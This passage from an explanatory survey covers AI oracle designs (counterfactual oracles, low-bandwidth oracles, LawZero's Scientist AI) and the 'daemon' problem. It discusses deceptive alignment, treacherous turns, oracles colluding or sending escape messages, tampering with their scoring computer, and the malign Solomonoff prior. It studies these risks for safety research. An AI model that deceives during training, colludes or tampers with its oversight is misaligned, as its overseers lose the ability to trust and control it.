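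One of Byrnes's new safeguards almost reverses the 2019 proposal. Suppose people secretly watch a predictor's expectations about share prices. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall. Its forecasts of rises come true more often, so it gradually stops forecasting falls. Byrnes suggested that people should either not act on what they see or tell the predictor they have seen it. The predictor could then learn that a price rose because people had read its expectations, a connection the 2019 proposal tried to prevent it from making.

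Byrnes had hoped to find a barrier that would keep a predictor from trying to affect the world outside its program, but he conceded that it wouldn't be perfect. He gave the example of people who believe the universe is a computer simulation. Some of them may try to influence whoever is running it, although everything they know comes from inside it. He thought a predictor was less likely to do the same, because training wouldn't reward it.

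Hubinger objected, as he had to partial agency, that training might produce a system that plans in the real world just because such a system was simpler. Byrnes expected a predictor that couldn't plan to be simpler and just as accurate. They disagreed about whether the abilities needed for prediction already include real-world planning, and Byrnes wasn't very certain of his answer.

### Asking about a world without predictors

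In his original post, Byrnes also suggested a precaution that doesn't depend on making the system self-unaware. Operators looking for an Alzheimer's cure could ask for a scenario in which a group with no access to AI oracles finds it. Otherwise, if an oracle has become famous for finding a cancer cure, the least improbable scenario may be one in which scientists in Mexico learn of the Alzheimer's cure from their oracle. The answer would then depend on what the system believes that oracle would say, as in the metal-box example. That could be a problem if the system falsely believed the oracle was manipulative, though Byrnes thought this would be a bizarrely specific mistake.

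In Maxwell's version, the user asks the predictor what would happen if people ignored its answer and those of any other superpredictors. A commenter on his follow-up suggested asking about a world without superpredictors, and putting that question to a system that doesn't model itself or its past predictions. Maxwell replied that this could work.

Excluding forecasts from the scenario removes the usual source of fixed points, because the response function no longer matters if nobody receives a forecast. The exclusion has to be broad, though, because predictor A could make the same revisions for anyone it believed to be always right, including a famous investor.

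The resulting answer may not apply to the real world. This matters little for a drug, which should work the same way whether or not oracles exist. But for the shaky bank, the answer is the chance of failure if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing that answer may change the bank's actual chance of failure.

The system also has to interpret the condition correctly. Suppose it gives a 98 per cent chance that AI oracles will be common in ten years, and in half of the remaining 2 per cent of futures, a war has destroyed the computer industry. If the system treats the absence of oracles as evidence about which future will occur, it will give this war a probability of 50 per cent and may describe medical research after it. The operators want the system to model a world without oracles but otherwise unchanged. Byrnes thought that a predictive world-model should be able to do this, but he didn't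 explain how to ensure that it would.

Operators might not notice if the system failed to exclude other AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that predictive models may predict the output of other AI systems without people realising it. If AI systems wrote much of the recent research in the training data, a question about human researchers could still produce an answer that an AI would have written. The operators also cannot check the forecast against an outcome, because the world they asked about never exists.

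## The counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Occasionally, at random, operators keep an answer secret until the event is over, so that they can check the forecast against what happened. Scientist AI, a newer design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training is intended never to reward it for those effects.

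### Scoring only the hidden answers

After the counterfactual oracle answers a question, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually its keepers switch it off with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

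Suppose the draw hides 1 per cent of answers, S is 1 minus the quadratic loss, and the shaky bank would fail 8 per cent of the time without a public forecast. If the oracle answers 8 per cent, its expected score is 0.93 when the answer stays hidden, so its expected reward is 0.0093. If it answers 95 per cent, its expected reward is only 0.0017. That answer would cause a run if people read it, but the oracle gets no reward when its answer is read. When the answer stays hidden, the depositors have no forecast to react to, and the bank usually survives.

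The expected value of F, given that the answer stays hidden, is the same for every o. The response function is flat, as it is for an eclipse, so an honest answer again maximises the expected score. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its keepers to release it. Even so, the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

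If 1 per cent of an oracle's answers stay hidden and only those are scored, a thousand questions yield about 990 usable answers but only about ten scored ones (usually between 4 and 16), so learning can be slow. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. At the same rate, an oracle asked about those companies at random would need about 10,000 questions on average to get a scored case for every company.

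Their experiment also shows that the design loses accuracy when its forecasts are published. If people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them.

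This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the earlier epidemic example, a counterfactual oracle would publish 90 per cent, the risk if nobody receives a warning. That forecast would protect people far better than the only self-fulfilling one.

The same work proposes hiding answers only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but the oracle's forecast of what would happen if no one read its answer would depend on that model being right.

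Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a simpler oracle with fixed probabilities replaces it. If publishing a forecast p makes the probability of an event f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the simple oracle gives 30 per cent, the real one forecasts 35 per cent. Developers could presumably train this version by publishing the simple forecast whenever they hide the real one. Its forecasts would describe a world closer to the actual one, and it wouldn't have to search for a fixed point.

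### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. It chooses from a list of answers that its operators consider safe, or sends messages too short to be dangerous. For example, it might name a company on a stock exchange and receive a reward based on how the company's shares rank after a week, from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

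This oracle learns from all 1,000 questions and can handle questions with no clear answer to check against. To find a promising research project, its operators could fund the project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out.

But the reward again depends on how readers react. Suppose the oracle can say only "fail" or "survive" about the shaky bank, and depositors react to these answers as they did to forecasts of a 95 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, respectively. "Fail" is right 95 per cent of the time and "survive" 90 per cent, so the oracle says "fail", and this one-bit answer is enough to ruin the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

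The operators also have to settle each reward before they ask the next question. Suppose a five-bit message is safe but an answer needs ten bits, so two oracles each supply half. If neither can receive its reward until both have answered, they can each send half of a dangerous message. The operators have a list of 32 safe five-bit messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 pairs those messages can form.

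### Tampering with the score

An answer hidden from people could still corrupt the computer that scores it. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai argued that this computer needs only a very simple program to measure how far the answer is from an independently recorded outcome. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine still does the measuring, so the design has the same weakness as any attempt to confine a system that is trying to escape. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* added that people couldn't check for tampering because they have promised not to look at the answer.

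Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, replied that gradient descent wouldn't favour tampering, so the danger would have to come from an inner optimiser with a different objective. Such an optimiser might alter either the computed loss or the recorded outcome, as in the debate about partial agency. Developers would need a system that reduces the distance between its answer and the outcome but acts as if it can't influence the record, even if it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and withdrew his claim that the simple scoring program solved the problem.

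Dai describes another case, in which an oracle predicts that a hostile government or AI will take over its training signal. If the oracle predicts that signal accurately, its answer could serve the hostile party.

### Oracles that affect one another

The counterfactual design assumes that hiding one answer leaves the public without a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid people from asking a second oracle the same question when the first answer stays hidden. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would obey, because people want all their questions answered and could easily rephrase one.

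Separate organisations can cause the same problem without breaking any rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the chance of a price rise is 30 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast. A single counterfactual oracle answers 30. With two, each independently hiding 1 per cent of its answers, the public nearly always sees one oracle's forecast when the other's is hidden. If both oracles give the same answer p, they learn to satisfy

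p = 0.99(0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.01(0.3),

which gives 39.8 per cent. That is almost the fixed point of 40. Neither oracle gains by influencing its own outcomes, but each learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. A commenter under Dai's post noted that the organisations could avoid this by sharing one random draw. Both answers would then disappear together, and both oracles would learn to say 30.

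Oracles might also cooperate without any communication. *Oracle paper* considers an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles do. If it sends a message that would free it, other oracles have probably done the same, and one of them may already be free and about to release it before the shutdown. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* discusses a related worry, that oracles might want later copies of themselves to succeed. The reply there is that an agent has no reason to escape if it counts only the causal effects of its action on its current reward. The score alone doesn't guarantee that training produces such an agent.

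### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

A sufficiently capable model could work out that people read most of its answers and deduce which ones would be self-fulfilling, even if it were scored only on cases where nobody read the answer. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone asked about a fight between Harry Potter and Superman, who may choose an answer that will impress their friends even though the question is about fiction.

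The random draw provides a partial defence because it happens after the oracle answers. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that any answer might therefore become training data, and a learner that can't predict the draw can't behave differently in training and in use. An oracle that regularly gave self-fulfilling answers would also give them when nobody was reading, which would lower its score.

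This works less well for rare behaviour. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are hidden at random, and the oracle gives a self-fulfilling answer to one question in 10,000. In a million questions, it gives 100 such answers, and there is a 37 per cent chance that people see all of them. Random hiding offers little protection against a single disastrous answer, because there is a 99 per cent chance that people would read it.

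A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* feared that an oracle that learns from only 1 per cent of its answers might be badly trained and hit on an escape message by accident. The commenter also feared that the many zero rewards might confuse it. Others replied that such an accident was extremely unlikely, and that developers could skip the update when people read an answer. Developers could also train the oracle on old data first and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date.

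### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, the design separates a world model, which forms theories to explain observations, from an inference engine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The long-term plan is to train both from scratch to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the initial beliefs and the data:

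P(event | data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(event | theory, data).

Suppose that, given the data, one theory has a probability of 70 per cent and its rival 30 per cent. Under the first theory the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and under the second it has a 60 per cent chance. The overall probability of failure is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 per cent, and the calculation does not include anyone's preference about what happens to the bank.

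Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of any statement. An Explainer proposes unobserved facts that might bear on the question, the Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages over them. They call the Predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, when those answers depend only on the data and initial beliefs and not on the effects of giving them.

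The argument that no goal should emerge in LawZero's system begins with the training data. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. LawZero's system would therefore record most text as a fact about who said what. It would store a claim from the Flat Earth Society as something the society published, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

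Training then uses a fixed dataset and ignores what happens after people receive the answers. This also bars developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on their results in use, because that would bring back the outer loop that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to exploit their influence. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the aim as maximising intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and the means of affecting the world.

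### How Scientist AI treats its own answers

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, Scientist AI forecasts what will happen once people read its answer. The Predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, an event set from outside, and estimates the chance of failure for any published figure, such as 10 or 95 per cent. This means it estimates the response function f without having to choose a point on it.

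A separate program, the scaffold, chooses what to publish. It looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(failure | do(published forecast = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. For the shaky bank, both 10 and 95 per cent qualify. The scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower predicted risk of harm, so it would publish 10. If no figure qualifies, it can publish the one with the smallest discrepancy.

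A guardrail also compares the risk of harm if the system publishes an answer with the risk if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a panic is 2 per cent without the forecast and 5 per cent with it. Publishing the forecast then multiplies the odds of a panic by about 2.6, and the guardrail withholds the forecast if this factor exceeds a preset limit.

Somebody still has to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is very difficult. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the Predictor never optimises it. Looking for self-consistent forecasts can also produce a less protective forecast. In the epidemic example, the scaffold would publish the self-fulfilling forecast of 50 per cent instead of the counterfactual oracle's 90 per cent. Its operators could avoid this by asking what the risk would be without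 a warning.

Outcomes that follow a published forecast may enter the dataset for a later version of the Predictor. Kosoy's machine drifted towards one announcement because it treated such outcomes as independent evidence. If the dataset also includes the forecast that came before each outcome, the Predictor could attribute the outcome partly to that forecast. It would still have little evidence about the effects of forecasts that the scaffold never publishes.

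### What LawZero has proved

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian posterior does not favour one future over another when the two are interchangeable under the initial beliefs. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right.

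If left and right are interchangeable, the posterior can't do this, because any push at position 3 must be reversed at position −3. It could still steer the marker to 0, since that treats both sides alike. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

Real training only approximates the posterior, so the main theorem concerns imperfect Predictors. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. At every stage of training,

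P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a group by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short algebra, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

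But it is hard to believe that a neural network's mistakes would be independent, because one flaw in how it represents risk could cause all 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if harmful mistakes lie along directions in which the network can change without much effect on its loss. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. But Hubinger's objection to partial agency applies here too, since training might favour a network with a goal because it is simpler, even if training doesn't reward the goal itself.

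Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. A simpler result avoids C and R by letting computing power grow without limit, so that the Predictor approaches the posterior. This result requires the posterior to be safe behind the guardrail, which may not hold if the data don't reveal the relevant hazards.

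The guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor. They apply to only one Predictor at a time, so they don't address the feedback that can undermine two counterfactual oracles. LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

### Evidence and criticism so far

The 2026 paper doesn't test a working Scientist AI. It gives only requirements for converting text into facts and attributed claims, and leaves the main assumptions about language and accuracy to be tested in later experiments.

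In one experiment, LawZero found that language models can recognise dropout, the random switching off of parts of a network, in their own processing. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model might be able to tell that it is in training regardless of the data it receives. The counterfactual oracle's random draw is less vulnerable to this kind of detection because it happens after the oracle answers, provided that the oracle produces hidden and published answers in the same way.

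Bengio has also addressed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It accepts that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations, and relies on coordinated mistakes being rare to limit the danger.

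Other researchers question whether Scientist AI would work as a guardrail for more capable agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. If the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, there would be no clear reason to use the untrusted agent. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the Predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

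## Daemons inside a predictor

The safety arguments for the counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI both depend on training not producing a system with its own aims, like the strategist in Demski's parable. Researchers have looked for such systems among the hypotheses of an ideal reasoner and inside trained neural networks.

### Where the word comes from

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces the idea of daemons to a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. The term comes from Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which the wiki dates to "probably" 2016 and *Embedded Agency* dates to 2015. Under Arbital's definition, heavily optimising a system can turn it into an optimiser, which is called a daemon, especially if it is more powerful than the original process or has different goals.

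Humans are again the example, because their goals stopped leading reliably to more descendants once they began to share ideas and their abilities grew very fast. Arbital warns against taking comfort in humans having turned out kinder than natural selection, since nothing makes that likely for a daemon inside an AI. Arbital also described all AI systems of the time as probably too weak to produce daemons.

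Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* lists "daemon" as an earlier name for any mesa-optimizer, whether or not it seeks influence.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length but ignores how long the program runs. A loop that repeats 10¹⁰⁰ times can count as simpler than one that repeats 7,394,028,615 times, because the larger number is shorter to write.

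Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language to show how the shortest program can be one that runs code written in another language. The invented language is Python, except that programmers have to type every letter of code ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as ordinary Python code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type each letter of "exec" ten times and put the rest in quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacked, nearly every short program would bypass them.

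In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the shortest programs for predicting our world might take a detour through another universe. His argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody uses Solomonoff induction to predict the data from a camera and makes important decisions based on the predictions.
2. An honest program for those data has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out one camera from everything in the universe, which takes many bits.
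3. Some very short programs simulate other universes with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve and spread through it. The program doesn't have to describe that life, so the life adds nothing to its length.
4. Some of these beings realise that their universe is simple, and that it therefore influences anyone who predicts by Solomonoff induction.
5. They work out the simplest ways for a program to read data out of their universe, such as recording one location at regular intervals, and take control of those locations.
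6. They simulate worlds where people use Solomonoff induction for important decisions, and write out accurate predictions of those people's data. Their program gains weight each time a prediction is right.
7. At a moment that matters to them, they write a false prediction that leads people to do what they want.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later turns against its users needs no extra bits for the betrayal. The beings it simulates decide to betray the users, just as they decided to predict well, so the betrayal doesn't have to be written into the program.

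Xu also estimates how long such a program would be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a simple rule. The shortest known programs for it range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take 8 bytes and that a rule for reading the output would take 2. His total is about 16 bytes, and he gives a wider range of 10 to 1,000.

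To outweigh the honest program, the beings have to save more bits than it takes to describe their universe. They can save bits by ignoring worlds that don't interest them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of Solomonoff induction that favours these particular beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by between a billion and a trillion, which saves 30 to 40 bits. But even a 10-byte description of their universe takes 80 bits, so on these figures they don't save enough.

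The honest program also needs bits for other information that the beings might get without them. Cole Wyeth gives an example in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction allows for data from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program needs bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on a robot. The beings consider only places where somebody makes decisions, which gives them most of this information without extra bits. Wyeth thinks the argument depends on whether the laws of their universe take more bits to describe than the location of our predictor, and he finds the answer unclear.

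### Doubts about the other universe

The beings have to care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Christiano replies that an unlikely motive makes little difference, since a plan that one civilisation in a thousand would adopt adds only about ten bits to the hypothesis's description length.

Different civilisations might also want different things and cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks that a single universe may dominate any given decision, because each additional bit halves a universe's weight. If a hundred universes had equal weight, each could try to influence the decision with 1 per cent probability, and so expect a hundredth of the gains.

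Even if beings in a simulated universe want to control the program's output, they may find it hard because they can't tell from the inside which part of their universe the program reads. They can guess the simplest possibilities and write to many of them at once, but they won't be able to write to all of them. For example, a program that reads one cell starting at the first moment produces a great deal of output before any life exists to control it. If the program instead reads some complicated feature of their society, they can't send a false prediction without changing that society.

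They also need enough computing power to simulate other universes in detail. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise long running times, but the beings could have used the same computers for something else they value. Xu replies that they can spread this computation over the many universes they hope to influence. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the related doubt that the argument only works if understanding Solomonoff induction well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One reply there is that such gaps are very common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

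Demski pointed out that the beings probably have to evolve fairly early. A program that reads their predictions has to specify when to start reading, and a very late time may take many bits to describe. Xu is less worried about this because some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but one of those numbers would have to correspond to a time that suits the beings.

The hypothesis that the beings are about to interfere should also lose weight each time an important decision passes without interference. Wyeth expects a predictor to learn eventually that nobody will interfere, although this could take many years. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai describes how the beings could prevent this. After interfering in one simulation, they could stop it and reuse the computer to simulate our world again up to the latest moment, without interfering before then. The number of simulations about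 to diverge from our world would then stay the same.

Wyeth once dismissed the whole argument, because a reasoner with good evidence that it is in a simulation ought to take the possibility seriously. He changed his mind after discussions with Demski, Kosoy and others. People know that whatever is predicting their universe must be part of it, but Solomonoff induction can't represent worlds that contain it, so it doesn't predict that it is running on a computer. It therefore wouldn't predict receiving data from a robot, and might accept a strange explanation for it. Wyeth compares this to someone reasoning that they could have been a rock, that a thinking creator would explain why they aren't, and that they had better do what the creator wants. He now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that Solomonoff induction isn't malign in practice.

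### Versions that a computer could run

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the argument matters for real predictors only if a weaker form of it holds. The speed prior reduces a program's weight according to the logarithm of its running time. If a program has to run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps before its inhabitants evolve and start predicting, it loses as much weight as if it were 100 bits longer. Another precaution is to use obscure historical data to choose the programming language in which program length is measured. The beings would then have to simulate our history very precisely to know which version of the induction they were trying to influence.

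A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests considering only programs below a certain length and running time, all with equal initial weight. Such a predictor comes with a guarantee that its total loss exceeds that of any good program on the list by at most roughly that program's length in bits. Another commenter objects that a daemon can do harm within this limit. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long. Giving a 1 per cent chance to something that then happens adds about 6.6 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows about 150 such mistakes, and a daemon may need only one. The guarantee also doesn't cover forecasts about actions that nobody takes, because no outcome ever tests them.

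Kosoy thinks it is wrong to blame the problem on the oddities of Solomonoff induction. In a review under Xu's post, she imagines a being who wakes in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned her to save their world. The being learns how that world works, but can't explain why she is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. She calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like the wizards' from the point of view of its most important decision-maker. Since this explains her position, she begins to serve the simulators.

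According to Kosoy, this reasoning requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out what other civilisations are like. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also claims that Solomonoff induction isn't essential.

One commenter thought the summoned being's motives were unlike those of humans, who rarely let an abstract argument override what is in front of them. He couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument. He would rather build an AI that stops and asks its supervisor when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would always be stopping. She argued that if the AI tolerated some conflict, the simulation hypothesis would win, because that hypothesis explains so much more from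 the AI's point of view. She added that people do very strange things when they believe a god will reward them for doing so.

### Networks that learn to search

A daemon could also arise from training itself, without any influence from another universe. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider a system that learns to search because searching helps it do well in training. A network couldn't store a good reply to every chess position, but it could store the rules and a method for comparing moves. The method is much shorter than a list of replies and also works in positions that never came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect training to favour search when tasks vary widely and the network has limited room. They expect learned search to be less likely if training penalises long computations, or if developers supply a search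 procedure so the network doesn't have to learn one.

A predictor may also develop the ability to plan because many of the things it predicts result from people's plans. To forecast a general's next move, for example, it may have to work out which moves would achieve the general's aims. This requires representing the general's aims, but the predictor need not have any of its own.

Training scores only a system's answers, so it can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same answers. Suppose developers train a predictor on a regulator's list of failed banks. One system might search for the answer that best reflects whether a bank can repay its depositors, and another for the answer that best matches the regulator's list. If the list was always right during training, both systems get the same score. Their answers differ once the regulator starts keeping some failures secret. Alignment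 Forum states the general point strongly, saying that the learned optimiser typically won't pursue exactly the same objective as the training process.

Neither of these systems is a daemon in the narrow sense, because neither uses its predictions to gain influence. Hubinger and colleagues call the more dangerous case deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has an aim that its developers don't share, and it will answer 1,000 questions in training and a million afterwards. If it pursues its aim from the start, training will soon change that aim, so it does better to predict honestly until training ends and then pursue the aim in the million answers that follow. This strategy requires a system to care about what happens after the current question, understand that training could change it, and expect training to end.

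A pure predictor might have fewer problems because its intended aim, to give accurate probabilities, is about as simple as an aim can be. Training may therefore be less likely to produce a substitute. But simplicity doesn't rule out deception, since a deceptive system can also have a simple aim and work out for itself that it should predict well.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be a daemon

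In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether a daemon could survive if developers selected only for efficiency. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon. His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some standard of accuracy.

He suspected it could not. Suppose a daemon uses a million gates to make predictions and another thousand to decide whether predicting well serves its purposes. During training the answer is always yes. Replacing the thousand gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and has no way to decide to predict badly.

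Proving this is difficult because the parts of a circuit may not separate neatly. A daemon could be scrambled the way cryptographers scramble a program to hide how it works. A smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could find it by examining the daemon. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a way to build it. Christiano added that nobody had defined a daemon clearly enough to state the theorem.

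Some problems also involve predicting someone who reasons. The smallest circuit that predicts a scheming politician may have to work through the politician's schemes, so a theorem would have to exclude such problems or define daemons so that this reasoning doesn't count as one.

Hubinger has argued that even very fast programs could be malign. As Xu summarises the argument, the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network that solves it and then run that network. Searching for an especially fast network would take longer, so the fastest program overall might use a network that wastes some time, and a daemon could use that time to plan. Removing unnecessary gates from the whole program doesn't remove them from a network that the program creates while running.

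Christiano didn't think the question was very important in itself, because almost all practical training strongly favours simple descriptions, and a short description can lead to a very long computation. He hoped that answering this easier question would produce ideas for the harder one.

### How self-fulfilling predictions help a daemon

The daemons described so far all gain influence by predicting a world they haven't yet affected. If people act on the predictions, a daemon can also gain influence by making its own predictions come true.

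Suppose a predictor uses Bayes' rule to weigh two hypotheses, a daemon and a rival, and the daemon starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. Announcing the daemon's prediction makes it come true. The daemon gives that outcome a probability of 0.99, while the rival, whose predictions don't depend on announcements, gives it 0.5. Each time this happens, the update multiplies the daemon's odds by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98.

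| Announced predictions that came true | Odds of daemon to rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 30 to 1,000 |
| 10 | 926 to 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,834 to 1,000 |
| 20 | 858 to 1 |

The daemon overtakes its rival after 11 rounds, although it has no better understanding of anything except the effect of its own announcements.

Those 11 rounds may take a long time to arrive. Kosoy's machine, which announces outcomes by sampling from its beliefs, would at first choose the daemon's prediction about once in 1,000 rounds. If the daemon agrees with its rival whenever the machine announces something else, it needs about 2,000 rounds on average to overtake, half of them before its first prediction is announced. If an announced prediction fails, the daemon's odds fall by a factor of 50 and take six more successes to recover.

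An honest rival hypothesis that accounted for the effect of announcements would also give the outcome a probability of 0.99, so the daemon would gain no advantage over it. This is a reason to record each published forecast alongside its outcome, as Scientist AI could do. A predictor whose hypotheses all ignore its announcements is much easier for a daemon to exploit.

In her comment under Maxwell's post, Kosoy describes how such a daemon might predict accurately until a "treacherous turn", then make a prediction designed to have irreversible consequences in its favour. If that prediction turns out to be false, the predictor will give the daemon less weight, but perhaps too late. A daemon with odds of 858 to 1 would still have odds of 17 to 1 after assigning 99 per cent probability to something false. If the treacherous prediction is self-fulfilling, it comes true, and the update that would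 normally penalise a bad hypothesis gives the daemon more weight.

Kosoy also thinks that a sufficiently powerful predictor is likely to consider that its universe might be a simulation. That would give the beings in Christiano's argument a way to influence it, if the predictor could guess what they wanted it to say.

Demski's "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction" (2020) describes a daemon that gains influence by making the world harder to predict. The title refers to an idea in evolutionary biology, which an essay on Read the Sequences illustrates with an imagined gene that leads its carriers to save their whole species from some threat. The gene still becomes rarer, because selection depends on relative fitness and those without the gene are saved too. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears, and the species dies out soon afterwards.

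Bayes' rule likewise compares hypotheses with one another. Demski imagines a predictor whose hypotheses can write notes in a diagnostic log that people read. A hypothesis that used its notes to make the world more predictable would also help competing hypotheses, the free riders described in *Partial Agency*. If it instead used them to persuade people to do something only it had predicted, it would have no free riders.

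Suppose the daemon starts at 1 to 1,000 again, and its note leads somebody to do something bizarre. The daemon gave this a probability of 90 per cent and its rival gave it 1 per cent. Each such surprise multiplies the daemon's odds by 90, so two raise them to about 8 to 1. Meanwhile, selection among the hypotheses has made the predictor as a whole less accurate. It gave the first surprise a probability of only about 1.1 per cent.

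The log fills a gap in the economist's argument from the parable by letting part of a machine cause a surprise without openly forecasting it. Demski also thought that similar problems could arise without a log when predictions influence events. His example assumes that people read notes from a hypothesis with little weight, although he expects them to pay more attention to notes from more likely hypotheses.

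### Search inside real networks

In the last few years, researchers have found evidence of search and planning inside trained networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela, a strong chess program. They trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activity. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

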